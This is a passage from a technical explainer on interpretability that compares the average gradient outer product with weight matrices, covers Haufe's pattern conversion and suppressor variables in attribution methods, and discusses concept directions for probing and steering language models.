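The AGOP and PCA can pick out opposite directions. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = 3x_2$, and its two inputs are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. The gradient is (0, 3) everywhere, so

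$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is $x_1$, which has 99% of the variance and no effect on the output. The leading eigenvector of the AGOP, $G$, is $x_2$. If the model is a single neuron with weights (0, 3), then $W^\top W$ equals $G$.

However, the AGOP measures the effect of a step of fixed size, regardless of how much the data vary in that direction. If the model were $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 3x_2$, the leading eigenvector would be about (0.16, 0.99), still almost entirely $x_2$, even though $x_1$ would contribute 25 to the variance of the output and $x_2$ only 9.

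### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes $W^\top W$ proportional to the AGOP in every layer. This is the neural feature ansatz, where "ansatz" means an educated guess about the form of a solution. Later versions allow a power $s > 0$:

$$W^\top W \propto G^{\,s}.$$

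Raising $G$ to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. Under the ansatz, directions therefore have the same order whether they are ranked by the layer's weights or by the output's sensitivity, although the differences between directions may be larger in one ranking than in the other.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this in ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. To limit the influence of the random starting weights, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted every layer's starting weights before computing $W^\top W$. On CelebA photographs, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 for four attributes: smiling, rosy cheeks, neckties and five o'clock shadow. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas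 and Agarwala, 2024) reports that earlier studies also found high correlations in convolutional networks, vision transformers and GPT-style language models.

The match can expose features that the designers did not intend. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a person in a photograph wears lipstick, with 90.79% test accuracy. The diagonal of the AGOP, which gives the average squared slope for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region marked by the AGOP lowered it by 27.22 points. This test is good evidence of faithfulness because it changes the input, but it doesn't show what the network detected around the eyes, which could have been make-up or something else that tends to go with lipstick.

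They also put a small star, whose colour revealed the class, in the corner of photographs of trucks and planes. The network relied only on the star. In another version, with 553 training images, the network reached nearly 100% training accuracy while test accuracy stayed around 80%. Further training increased the weights on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

The leading eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ for faces look like faces. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that they strongly resemble "eigenfaces", the principal components of face photographs, and "Fisherfaces", which use labels. The resemblance to eigenfaces is weak evidence that the network performs PCA, because if a first layer starts near zero, its trained weight vectors are approximately weighted sums of training faces, and many such sums look like faces.

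### How gradient descent produces the match

Some correlation is unavoidable. If every neuron in a layer has zero weight on an input, the output cannot depend on that input through the layer, so both matrices have zeros there. More generally, let $a_i$ be the slopes of the output with respect to the neurons' sums on example $i$. The chain rule gives $\nabla f(x_i) = W^\top a_i$, and so

$$G = W^\top K W, \qquad K = \frac1n\sum_i a_i a_i^\top.$$

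If $K$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz would hold automatically with $s = 1$. Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether this explains the correlation. They trained a network to compute a sum of products of neighbouring inputs, $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_5x_1$, from data with many irrelevant inputs. The trained $K$ was far from the identity, but the correlation was 0.93. When they kept the eigenvalues of $K$ and replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the correlation fell to 0.53. Just over half of the correlation therefore did not depend on any alignment between $W$ and $K$, and the rest came from alignment produced by training.

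The alignment comes from the form of the update, which multiplies errors by inputs. If $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$, a short period of training changes the weights by

$$\Delta W \propto -\sum_i \ell'_i\, a_i\, x_i^\top.$$

The vectors $a_i$ appear both here and in $K$. Multiplying out gives

$$\Delta W^\top \Delta W \propto \sum_{i,j} \ell'_i\ell'_j\,\mathcal K_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top, \qquad \Delta W^\top K\,\Delta W \propto \sum_{i,j} \ell'_i\ell'_j\,(\mathcal K^2)_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top,$$

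where $\mathcal K_{ij} = a_i\cdot a_j$. The two sums contain the same inputs and the same errors, and differ only in whether they use $\mathcal K$ or its square. These two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the sums are often similar, and they are proportional if all of $\mathcal K$'s non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

When a layer's weights start at zero and it trains on a single example $x$, following the inputs is the same as following the output's sensitivity, because every weight vector is a multiple of $x$ and both $W^\top W$ and $G$ are multiples of $xx^\top$. With many examples, the errors determine which combinations of inputs enter the weights, and both matrices reflect those combinations.

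Beaglehole and colleagues proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, the correlation between the two sums approaches 1 at the start of training. Their theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where every direction has the same variance, so the match doesn't need dominant directions in the data.

In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the correlation was consistently higher for the change in the weights than for the weights themselves. The difference was largest early in training and in deeper layers. By the end of training, the two correlations were usually close, because the change had become larger than the starting weights. With large starting weights, $W^\top W$ can stay near the identity and never match the AGOP.

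The match also depends on the data. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a dataset whose labels make the two sums differ, and the early correlation fell as their calculations predicted. Their theory covers the beginning of training and doesn't guarantee that the match will persist.

### Depth changes the exponent

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the ansatz holds exactly with $s = 1/L$ for a network of $L$ linear layers, if the layers start out balanced. Layers are balanced when $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$ for each pair of neighbours. As in Ji and Telgarsky's proof, infinitesimally small steps of gradient descent keep the difference between these products constant, so a difference of zero stays zero.

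With two layers, the slopes of the output are the entries of $W_2W_1$, whatever the input. Substituting the balance condition gives

$$G = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 W_1^\top W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2.$$

The first layer's matrix is therefore the square root of the AGOP. Each further layer adds another factor of $W_1^\top W_1$, which leads to the exponent $1/L$. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, and the result holds in the limit. In simulations of training with random batches, the predicted exponent also gave the best match if the layers started balanced or weight decay was strong enough.

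Because of the exponent, weights can greatly understate differences in sensitivity. Suppose the average squared slope is 10,000 times as large along one eigenvector as along another. In a balanced network of five linear layers, the corresponding ratio in $W_1^\top W_1$ is only $10{,}000^{1/5} \approx 6.3$. The order of the directions is still correct.

### A ReLU network that breaks the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues also found a nonlinear network for which no exponent works. It computes

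$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

with two hidden neurons whose weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs are equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. Then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $G$ come from the quadrant where both neurons are active. They make (1, 1) the most sensitive direction on average, with an eigenvalue three times that of (1, −1). The weights favour no direction, and no positive power of $G$ is a multiple of the identity.

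This failure barely lowers the usual measures of agreement. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.89, and the correlation between their entries is exactly 1, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and a smaller one off it. Larger matrices rarely have such a simple form, but they can still be highly correlated and have different leading eigenvectors.

Tansley and colleagues add a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero. The network computes the same function as before, but $W^\top W$ is now four times $G$, so the ansatz holds with $s = 1$. The same function can therefore satisfy or violate the ansatz, depending on weights that don't affect the output.

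### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Weight decay would remove such an idle neuron, and it also leads to a relation that can be derived exactly. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the fact that the gradient is zero when training has converged. The total loss is the average of the losses $\ell_i$ on the individual examples plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.

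Let $x_i$ be the input that the layer receives on example $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the slopes of $\ell_i$ with respect to the neurons' sums. These slopes are the error signals that training sends back to the layer. Setting the gradient of the total loss to zero gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^\top + \lambda W = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^\top.$$

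Row $j$ of this equation describes neuron $j$:

$$w_j = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \delta_{ij}\, x_i.$$

Each neuron's weight vector is therefore a sum of the layer's inputs, weighted by the neuron's error signals. A neuron with an output weight of zero receives no error signal, so its weights must be zero.

Multiplying the equation for $W$ by $W^\top$ from the left turns $\delta_i$ into $W^\top\delta_i$. By the chain rule, this is $\nabla\ell_i$, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the layer's input. The result is the Features at Convergence Theorem:

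$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \nabla\ell_i\; x_i^\top.$$

The right-hand side combines what the layer receives with what the loss is sensitive to, while the AGOP contains only sensitivities. The theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix, and it doesn't require choosing an exponent.

In the two-input heartbeat dataset, the error signals turn the weights away from the dominant input direction. A single linear neuron trained with the squared loss and $\lambda = 0.1$ converges to weights of about (0.835, −0.815). The average of error times input is (0.0835, −0.0815), which equals the weights when divided by $\lambda$. The parts of the inputs along the dominant diagonal nearly cancel in this average because the errors have different signs.

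Without weight decay, a zero gradient would only mean that the errors times the inputs add up to zero, and the weights would drop out of the equation. The theorem doesn't apply before convergence either, but a related formula describes each step. *The Reference Matters* (2026) derives it for fine-tuning and shows that, to first order in the step size, the change in $W^\top W$ depends on the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to those inputs.

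### Where the two accounts disagree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the accounts in five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. At convergence, their formula generally correlated more strongly with $W^\top W$ than the AGOP did. It also did better than another proposed replacement for the AGOP, which uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. However, the correlation between their formula and the weights was low for most of training, then rose sharply to a near-perfect match, so the theorem describes the finished layer but is a poor guide to how it developed.

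They also designed data on which the accounts come apart completely. The target is

$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

Nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). One in 100,000 is a random combination of zeros, ones and twos. At the common input, the slopes are 0.02 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and zero for $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the AGOP concentrates on $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the network must also fit the rare inputs, and the product $x_3x_4$ has a coefficient 50 times larger, so the network's largest weights are on $x_3$ and $x_4$.

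In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the AGOP had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with $W^\top W$, compared with 0.994 for the theorem's formula. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that other settings of the same example can push the AGOP's similarity arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the exponent. The example is artificial, but it illustrates a general weakness of averages over a dataset. If a network relied on a watermark that appeared in very few images, the AGOP's entries for those pixels could be small even though the weights on them were large.

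### Learning features without gradient descent

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP to train models directly. They started from kernel machines, which predict the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't learn that some directions matter more than others. A recursive feature machine repeats three steps:

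1. Fit a kernel machine to the training data.
2. Compute its AGOP.
3. Rescale the inputs with a power of the AGOP, so that differences along sensitive directions count for more.

On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy, against 83.8% for the same kernel without the rescaling and 79.4% for neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) applied recursive feature machines to arithmetic modulo 61, where numbers return to 0 after 60. Test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds, then jumped to 100%, although the training loss was zero throughout. Neural networks make a similar jump on these tasks, and their $W^\top W$ develops the same striped pattern as the recursive feature machine's AGOP.

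These results show that the AGOP is enough to learn useful features, but they don't show that it causes features to form in networks trained by gradient descent. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced it with their own formula, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was almost the same (85.2% versus 85.1%). For a common family of kernels, both updates sum the same products of training examples and differ only in the weight given to each pair. After training on modular addition, the two sets of pair weights were nearly proportional. This helps explain why the ansatz often holds even though the theorem contains a different formula.

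*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that recursive feature machines also fall behind neural networks on arithmetic tasks when the training data has wrong labels or unevenly sampled examples. Changing how the method used the labels closed some or all of the gap. So the similarity between the two models' features doesn't make one a complete account of the other.

### What sensitive directions explain

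Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that many gradient-based explanations concern one input at a time, while $W^\top W$ captures what a layer selects across all the data. This makes it useful for finding an unwanted feature such as the star, but it can't explain a single decision. In the ReLU example, the most sensitive direction on average is (1, 1). But for the input (2, −1), the second neuron is off, so a small change to $x_2$ doesn't affect the output.

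The AGOP also discards the gradient's overall sign, so classifiers with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same AGOP even though they give opposite answers to every input. We also have to interpret its eigenvectors ourselves. In the first layer of an image network, we can display an eigenvector as a picture and guess what it shows, but in deeper layers it is a list of coefficients for combining activations.

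A large slope can also have a small effect. To show that a good model can have the wrong AGOP, Tansley and colleagues use functions such as $0.1\cos(100x_1) + x_2$. The first term changes the output by at most 0.2, but it oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$. A model that ignored $x_1$ would predict this function with an error of at most 0.1, yet its AGOP would point along $x_2$, while the function's AGOP points along $x_1$.

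### AGOP directions in language models

Researchers now use the AGOP to find directions for concepts in language models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), they recorded a language model's internal activations on labelled examples and trained a recursive feature machine to predict how strongly a concept was present. They then used the top eigenvectors of its AGOP to detect the concept or steer the language model towards it. MIT News reported the study's publication in *Science* in February 2026.

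Other methods produce candidate directions from the same activations. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes five, including PCA, the difference between class means, logistic regression and the recursive feature machine. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so an extra step orients the AGOP direction by its correlation with the labels. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also compares the AGOP direction with the difference in means and a linear classifier's weights. For a linear predictor, the top eigenvector of the AGOP is the weight vector, apart from its length and sign, so the AGOP extends the idea of a linear probe's direction to nonlinear predictors.

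These methods use the slopes of the added predictor, not of the language model's own output. The direction shows what information the predictor uses to recognise the concept, which the language model might not use. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the results show that language models "have these concepts in them". Successful detection supports this only in the sense that the activations contain enough information to identify the concept. Successful steering shows that later layers respond when someone pushes the activations along the direction, but those layers may not rely on it when processing ordinary prompts.

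## Does a weight vector show the pattern it detects?

A weight vector usually doesn't show the pattern it detects, because the weights must also cancel distractors, which are variations in the input unrelated to the class. For a linear classifier, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs recovers the signal pattern, the direction in which the inputs change with the class. Researchers have extended this conversion to deep networks and have tested attribution methods, which score each input for its part in a decision, on data where the signal pattern is known. Whether a method passes depends on whether "important" inputs are defined as those related to the class or those the model uses.

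### Converting weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two ways of relating data to a signal. A backward model, such as a classifier, calculates an estimate of the signal from the data, $\hat s = w\cdot x$. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the data:

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon$$

Each entry of the pattern $a$ gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one input, and $\varepsilon$ contains everything else.

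For centred data, every linear classifier has exactly one forward model in which $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. To find its pattern, we take the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$. The left side becomes $\Sigma w$, because $\hat s = w\cdot x$. The right side becomes $a$ times the variance of $\hat s$, which is $w^\top\Sigma w$. Therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

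In the two-input heartbeat dataset, the best weights are (1, −1), so $\Sigma w$ = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output variance is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). This is correct, because only the first sensor contains the signal. The conversion also works when the suppressor has the larger weight. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2), and $\Sigma w$ is (2.67, 0). Dividing by the output variance of 2.67 gives (1, 0) again.

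After training with the squared loss, the conversion gives $\Sigma w = b$, where $b$ is the covariance of the inputs with the label. The first gradient step from zero weights points in the same direction.

Whitened data would make the conversion unnecessary, but Haufe and colleagues note that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

A test of the conversion used 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The distractor made up 60% of the data, the signal 10%, and noise the rest. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After conversion, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

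The classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner consistently across repetitions, although it contained no signal. These weights would therefore have passed a significance test, but their role was to cancel the distractor. A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because a classifier may need a few suppressors to extract a signal that is present in many channels.

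Haufe and colleagues also tried the conversion on a real recording, for which nobody knows the true signal. They extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from 59 scalp electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. A small active region in the brain produces a smooth electrical field on the scalp, so a map of one component should resemble the field of such a region. The fields of the best-fitting regions correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only at 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights.

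### Patterns for inputs that the classifier ignores

The conversion gives the pattern of the classifier's output, which may differ from the pattern of the true signal. The cruder heartbeat classifier, with weights (1, 0), ignores the second sensor. Its $\Sigma w$ is (5, 4) and its output variance is 5, so its pattern is (1, 0.8). The pattern's value for the second sensor is large because the output still contains the heartbeat, which both sensors pick up.

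Haufe and colleagues warn that leftover noise in the output will appear in the pattern, and they suggest using the classifier's accuracy to decide whether to interpret the pattern. But high accuracy may not be enough. After ten steps of gradient descent, the heartbeat classifier gets 99.7% of labels right, yet its pattern is still proportional to (1, 0.42).

A pattern can be zero for an input the classifier depends on and large for one it doesn't use. We could avoid the second problem by using the inputs' covariance with the label instead of with the classifier's output, but the result would describe only the data.

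### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the conversion to deep networks by calculating a pattern for each neuron from the inputs that it receives. ReLU neurons need a modified formula. Since a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, the neuron's weights only have to cancel distractors in the inputs that give a positive sum. If $y$ is the neuron's sum, $E$ an average over all inputs and $E_+$ an average over those with $y > 0$, the modified pattern is

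$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[x\,y] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[x\,y] - w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]}.$$

The numerator measures how the inputs vary with the sum when the neuron is active. The denominator scales the result so that $w\cdot a_+ = 1$.

To calculate the gradient of an output with respect to an image, we work backwards from the output through the layers, multiplying by the weights $w$ of each active neuron. PatternNet does the same with $a_+$ in place of $w$ to estimate the signal in the image. PatternAttribution instead replaces $w$ with the elementwise product of $w$ and $a_+$ to estimate how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. For the best heartbeat classifier, the gradient is (1, −1), while both other methods give the second sensor zero.

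Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors influence real networks as strongly as they influence this toy example. They estimated the signal in each neuron's inputs in several ways, using VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet. They then subtracted each estimate from the inputs and measured how well a linear function could recover the neuron's output from the remainder, since a good estimate should leave little to recover.

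When Kindermans and colleagues assumed that the signal lay along the neuron's weight vector, subtracting it removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than subtracting a random direction. Subtracting the signal estimated from the patterns removed much more throughout the network. The patterns were designed to do well on this test, but the researchers fitted them on different images from those they used for the measurement. The result suggests that first-layer filters resemble the patterns they detect, while weights in higher layers mostly don't.

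They also tested whole attribution maps. They divided images into 9 × 9 pixel patches and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with those the map scored highest. The network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's maps. Maps from the simpler pattern $\Sigma w/(w^\top\Sigma w)$ did worse than maps from the weight direction, although the simpler pattern had done well on individual neurons in most layers. An accurate pattern for each neuron therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the whole network.

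### Attribution methods and suppressor variables

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what common attribution methods give on a problem like the heartbeat dataset. The table shows the results for the best heartbeat classifier, assuming a normally distributed disturbance. For methods that explain a single decision, the input is (2, 3), which gives an output of −1. Each method has its own units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

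| Method | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, inputs treated as independent | 2 | −3 |
| SHAP, correlations included | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| FIRM | 0.45 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

SHAP uses an idea from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. We reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average these changes over all possible orders. The simpler version of SHAP treats the inputs as independent, so on a linear model with centred inputs, each input's SHAP value is the input multiplied by its weight.

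The other version accounts for correlations but gives the suppressor an even larger share. If we know only that $x_1 = 2$, the expected output is 0.46, because a positive reading makes the label +1 more likely. If we know only that $x_2 = 3$, the expected output is 0. With both readings, it is −1. Revealing $x_2$ first changes nothing, and revealing it second lowers the output by 1.46, so its score, the average of the two changes, is −0.73. The $x_2$ reading is useless on its own, but it completes the evidence that the label is −1 once $x_1$ is known.

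Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling the second sensor, $x_2$, raises the average squared error from 0 to 8 and lowers the share of correct labels from 100% to 64%. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, measures how much the expected output varies with the value of a single input. The expected output is the same for every value of $x_2$, so its FIRM score is zero.

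Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), from the same group, tested attribution methods on small images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They arranged signal and distractor in an 8 × 8 grid the same way Haufe and colleagues had. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images, at several signal strengths. At the highest strength, the signal made up 8% of the mixture and the classifiers were almost always right.

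An attribution counted as correct if it ranked pixels with signal above pixels without it. The main score is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel, so random maps score 0.5 and perfect maps score 1. The pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1 at the highest signal strength. LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods based on shuffling. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs by passing it back through the network, did moderately well.

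In the example maps, most methods highlighted the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. LRP and the shuffling methods gave this corner more importance than the lower left, which contained only signal. The problem got worse when Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that the distractor contaminated all the remaining signal pixels.

This benchmark measures how well a method locates the signal, not how well it identifies what the output depends on. The scoring also favours the pattern, because the pattern estimates nearly the same quantity used to define the correct answer.

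PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored best on single images, but each method's maps closely matched its average map and barely resembled the image being explained. Wilming and colleagues infer that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. Unlike objects in photographs, the signal in this benchmark is always in the same place, so a method can score well by producing the same map every time.

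### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution did poorly on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark with nonlinear tasks and suppressors. Their own method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear model that LIME or a similar method has fitted to the classifier around one input. It then applies Haufe's conversion to this local model, giving more weight to training examples near the input. If $\tilde y$ is the local model's output, the pattern is

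$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ stabilises the result when there are few nearby examples.

They illustrate it with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, so neither signal predicts it alone. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, using the suppressor $x_3$ to cancel $d$. For an input with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -2$, the gradient of this product is (−2, 1, 3), so the suppressor gets the largest score. If both signals have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (−2, 1, 0), whatever the variance of $d$.

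This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the covariances among nearby examples are different. Suppose that $d$ also has variance 1 and that the influence of each example falls off with distance as a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The pattern is then proportional to (−0.75, 0.25, 0.5), so the suppressor's entry is nonzero again. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the correlations between the inputs disappear and the pattern approaches the original weights. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to describe the classifier. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation of this example, PatternLocal gave the suppressor almost no importance.

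XAI-TRIS contains 64 × 64 images of block shapes on a noisy background. In one task, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. In another, both shapes are always present and the class determines their signs. In a third, the shapes move and rotate. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which creates suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods and reduced the importance given to irrelevant pixels. They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions. Every method's settings were tuned on validation images for which the correct pixels are known. Ordinary photographs lack this information, so choosing a suitable neighbourhood would be harder.

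### When is an input important?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an attribution method must, at minimum, give non-zero importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. A suppressor has no such association, so it must get zero importance.

An axiom that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017 requires the opposite. If two inputs differ in one element and the model gives them different outputs, that element must get non-zero importance. The best heartbeat classifier outputs 2 for (2, 0) and −1 for (2, 3), so the second sensor must get some importance. No method can meet both requirements on this dataset. The cruder classifier's pattern, (1, 0.8), fails the first requirement. It also fails the second half of the axiom, which requires zero importance for any element that the model ignores.

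The two sides answer different questions about the second sensor:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does its reading tell us anything about the label by itself? | No |
| Does the output change if only this reading changes, for example through a fault? | Yes |
| Does the output change if the heart beats more strongly? | No, because both readings change and the effects cancel |
| Would a classifier do worse without it? | Yes, it would get 69% of labels right instead of 100% |

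Wilming and colleagues argue that correlated inputs cannot vary independently, so changing one input at a time reveals little about a model in normal use. This is a good objection to using the gradient to describe what happens when the heartbeat changes. The objection is weaker for a broken sensor or a deliberate attack, which can change one reading without changing the other.

The case for the statistical requirement is strongest when people want to learn about the world. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Similarly, the smallest change that flips the heartbeat classifier's decision lowers the second reading by a little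 over 0.5, but lowering that reading would not change the brain signal.

Leaving out suppressors could be harmful for someone checking the model itself. If a hospital learnt that sex had zero importance and stopped recording it, the model's diagnoses would get worse. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to know which inputs the model uses in order to remove the rest. They point out that a regulator checking a hiring model needs to know more, because a non-zero weight on a protected attribute could mean either that the model uses the attribute to predict performance or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input.

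The regulator needs both the weights and the relationships between the inputs to tell whether an input is used to cancel a disturbance or as separate evidence. With weights (1, −1), the classifier subtracts the disturbance when the two inputs share one. If the inputs were independent, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence. A report that gave both the weights and the pattern would let the regulator distinguish these cases, which a single importance score can't do.

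It is uncertain how often suppressors matter outside constructed examples. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that hide part of the scene could act as suppressors in photographs. Wilming and colleagues say the effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications.

### Concept vectors and linear probes

The difference between weights and patterns also matters inside a network, where activations replace sensor readings. A concept vector is a direction in the activations meant to represent something people recognise, such as stripes. Researchers often take the weights of a linear probe trained to detect the concept as its vector. Frederik Pahde and colleagues argued in 2022 that distractors can turn these weights away from the concept, and proposed using pattern-based concept vectors instead.

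With two classes, the signal pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a linear probe, multiplies this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Gjølbye and colleagues note that Haufe's conversion completely removes the influence of suppressors in this case.

To compare the two directions, suppose the two heartbeat readings are instead activations in a language model, and $s$ indicates whether a statement is true. The other variable, $d$, is unrelated to the statement's truth but affects both activations.

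| | Probe weights (1, −1) | Difference of means (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right when we read the activations along this direction | 100% | 69% |
| Labels right for a new linear probe after we remove this direction | 60% | 50% |
| Effect on the second activation when we move along this direction | It changes | None |

The probe weights are better for predicting the label, but the difference of means is better for erasing it from the activations. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves only the sum of the activations, $s + 2d$, which still contains some of the signal. Removing the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0), leaves only $d$.

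The two directions also change an activation differently. The false statement (2, 3) has $d = 3$. Adding the full difference of means, (2, 0), gives (4, 3), which is the activation of a true statement with the same $d$. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 2), which also belongs to a true statement but has $d = 2$. Any later layer that uses $d$ for another purpose would receive a different value.

The later layers determine which direction changes the model's behaviour more. If their output is $v\cdot x$, adding $\delta$ to the activations changes it by $v\cdot\delta$. When $v = (1, -1)$, a step of length 1 changes the output by 1.41 along the probe direction and by 1 along the difference of means. When $v = (1, 0)$, the output depends only on the first activation, and the same steps change it by 0.71 and 1. The direction of a highly accurate probe can therefore be less effective for an intervention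 than the difference of means.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compared such directions in language models, using true and false statements. They reported that differences of class means influenced the models' outputs more than the directions found by logistic regression did. One possible reason is that the models' later layers did not cancel the same distractors as the probe.

The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the true statements in a dataset were also longer, moving activations along this direction would change whatever represents length as well as truth, and we couldn't tell which of the two had changed the model's answers. Comparing true and false statements of equal length would rule out length as the cause.

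## Can a network be built so that aligned weights explain its output?

Such a network can be built, to a useful extent. In an ordinary network, weights that cancel a distractor usually don't resemble the inputs. Researchers have built networks in which a neuron can only produce a large output if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. The layers of such a network also multiply out to a single matrix that gives the output exactly. This matrix is exact only for the input that produced it, so it can leave out things that the output depends on. Most of these networks are slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and a few are much less accurate.

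### Dynamic alignment units

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, replaced a neuron's fixed weight vector with one that the neuron calculates afresh for each input. Their dynamic alignment unit computes

$$w(x)\cdot x, \qquad w(x) = g(ABx + b),$$

where training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $b$. The function $g$ keeps the direction of its argument but limits its length to 1. The output therefore has an upper bound:

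$$w(x)\cdot x = \|w(x)\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta \le \|x\|.$$

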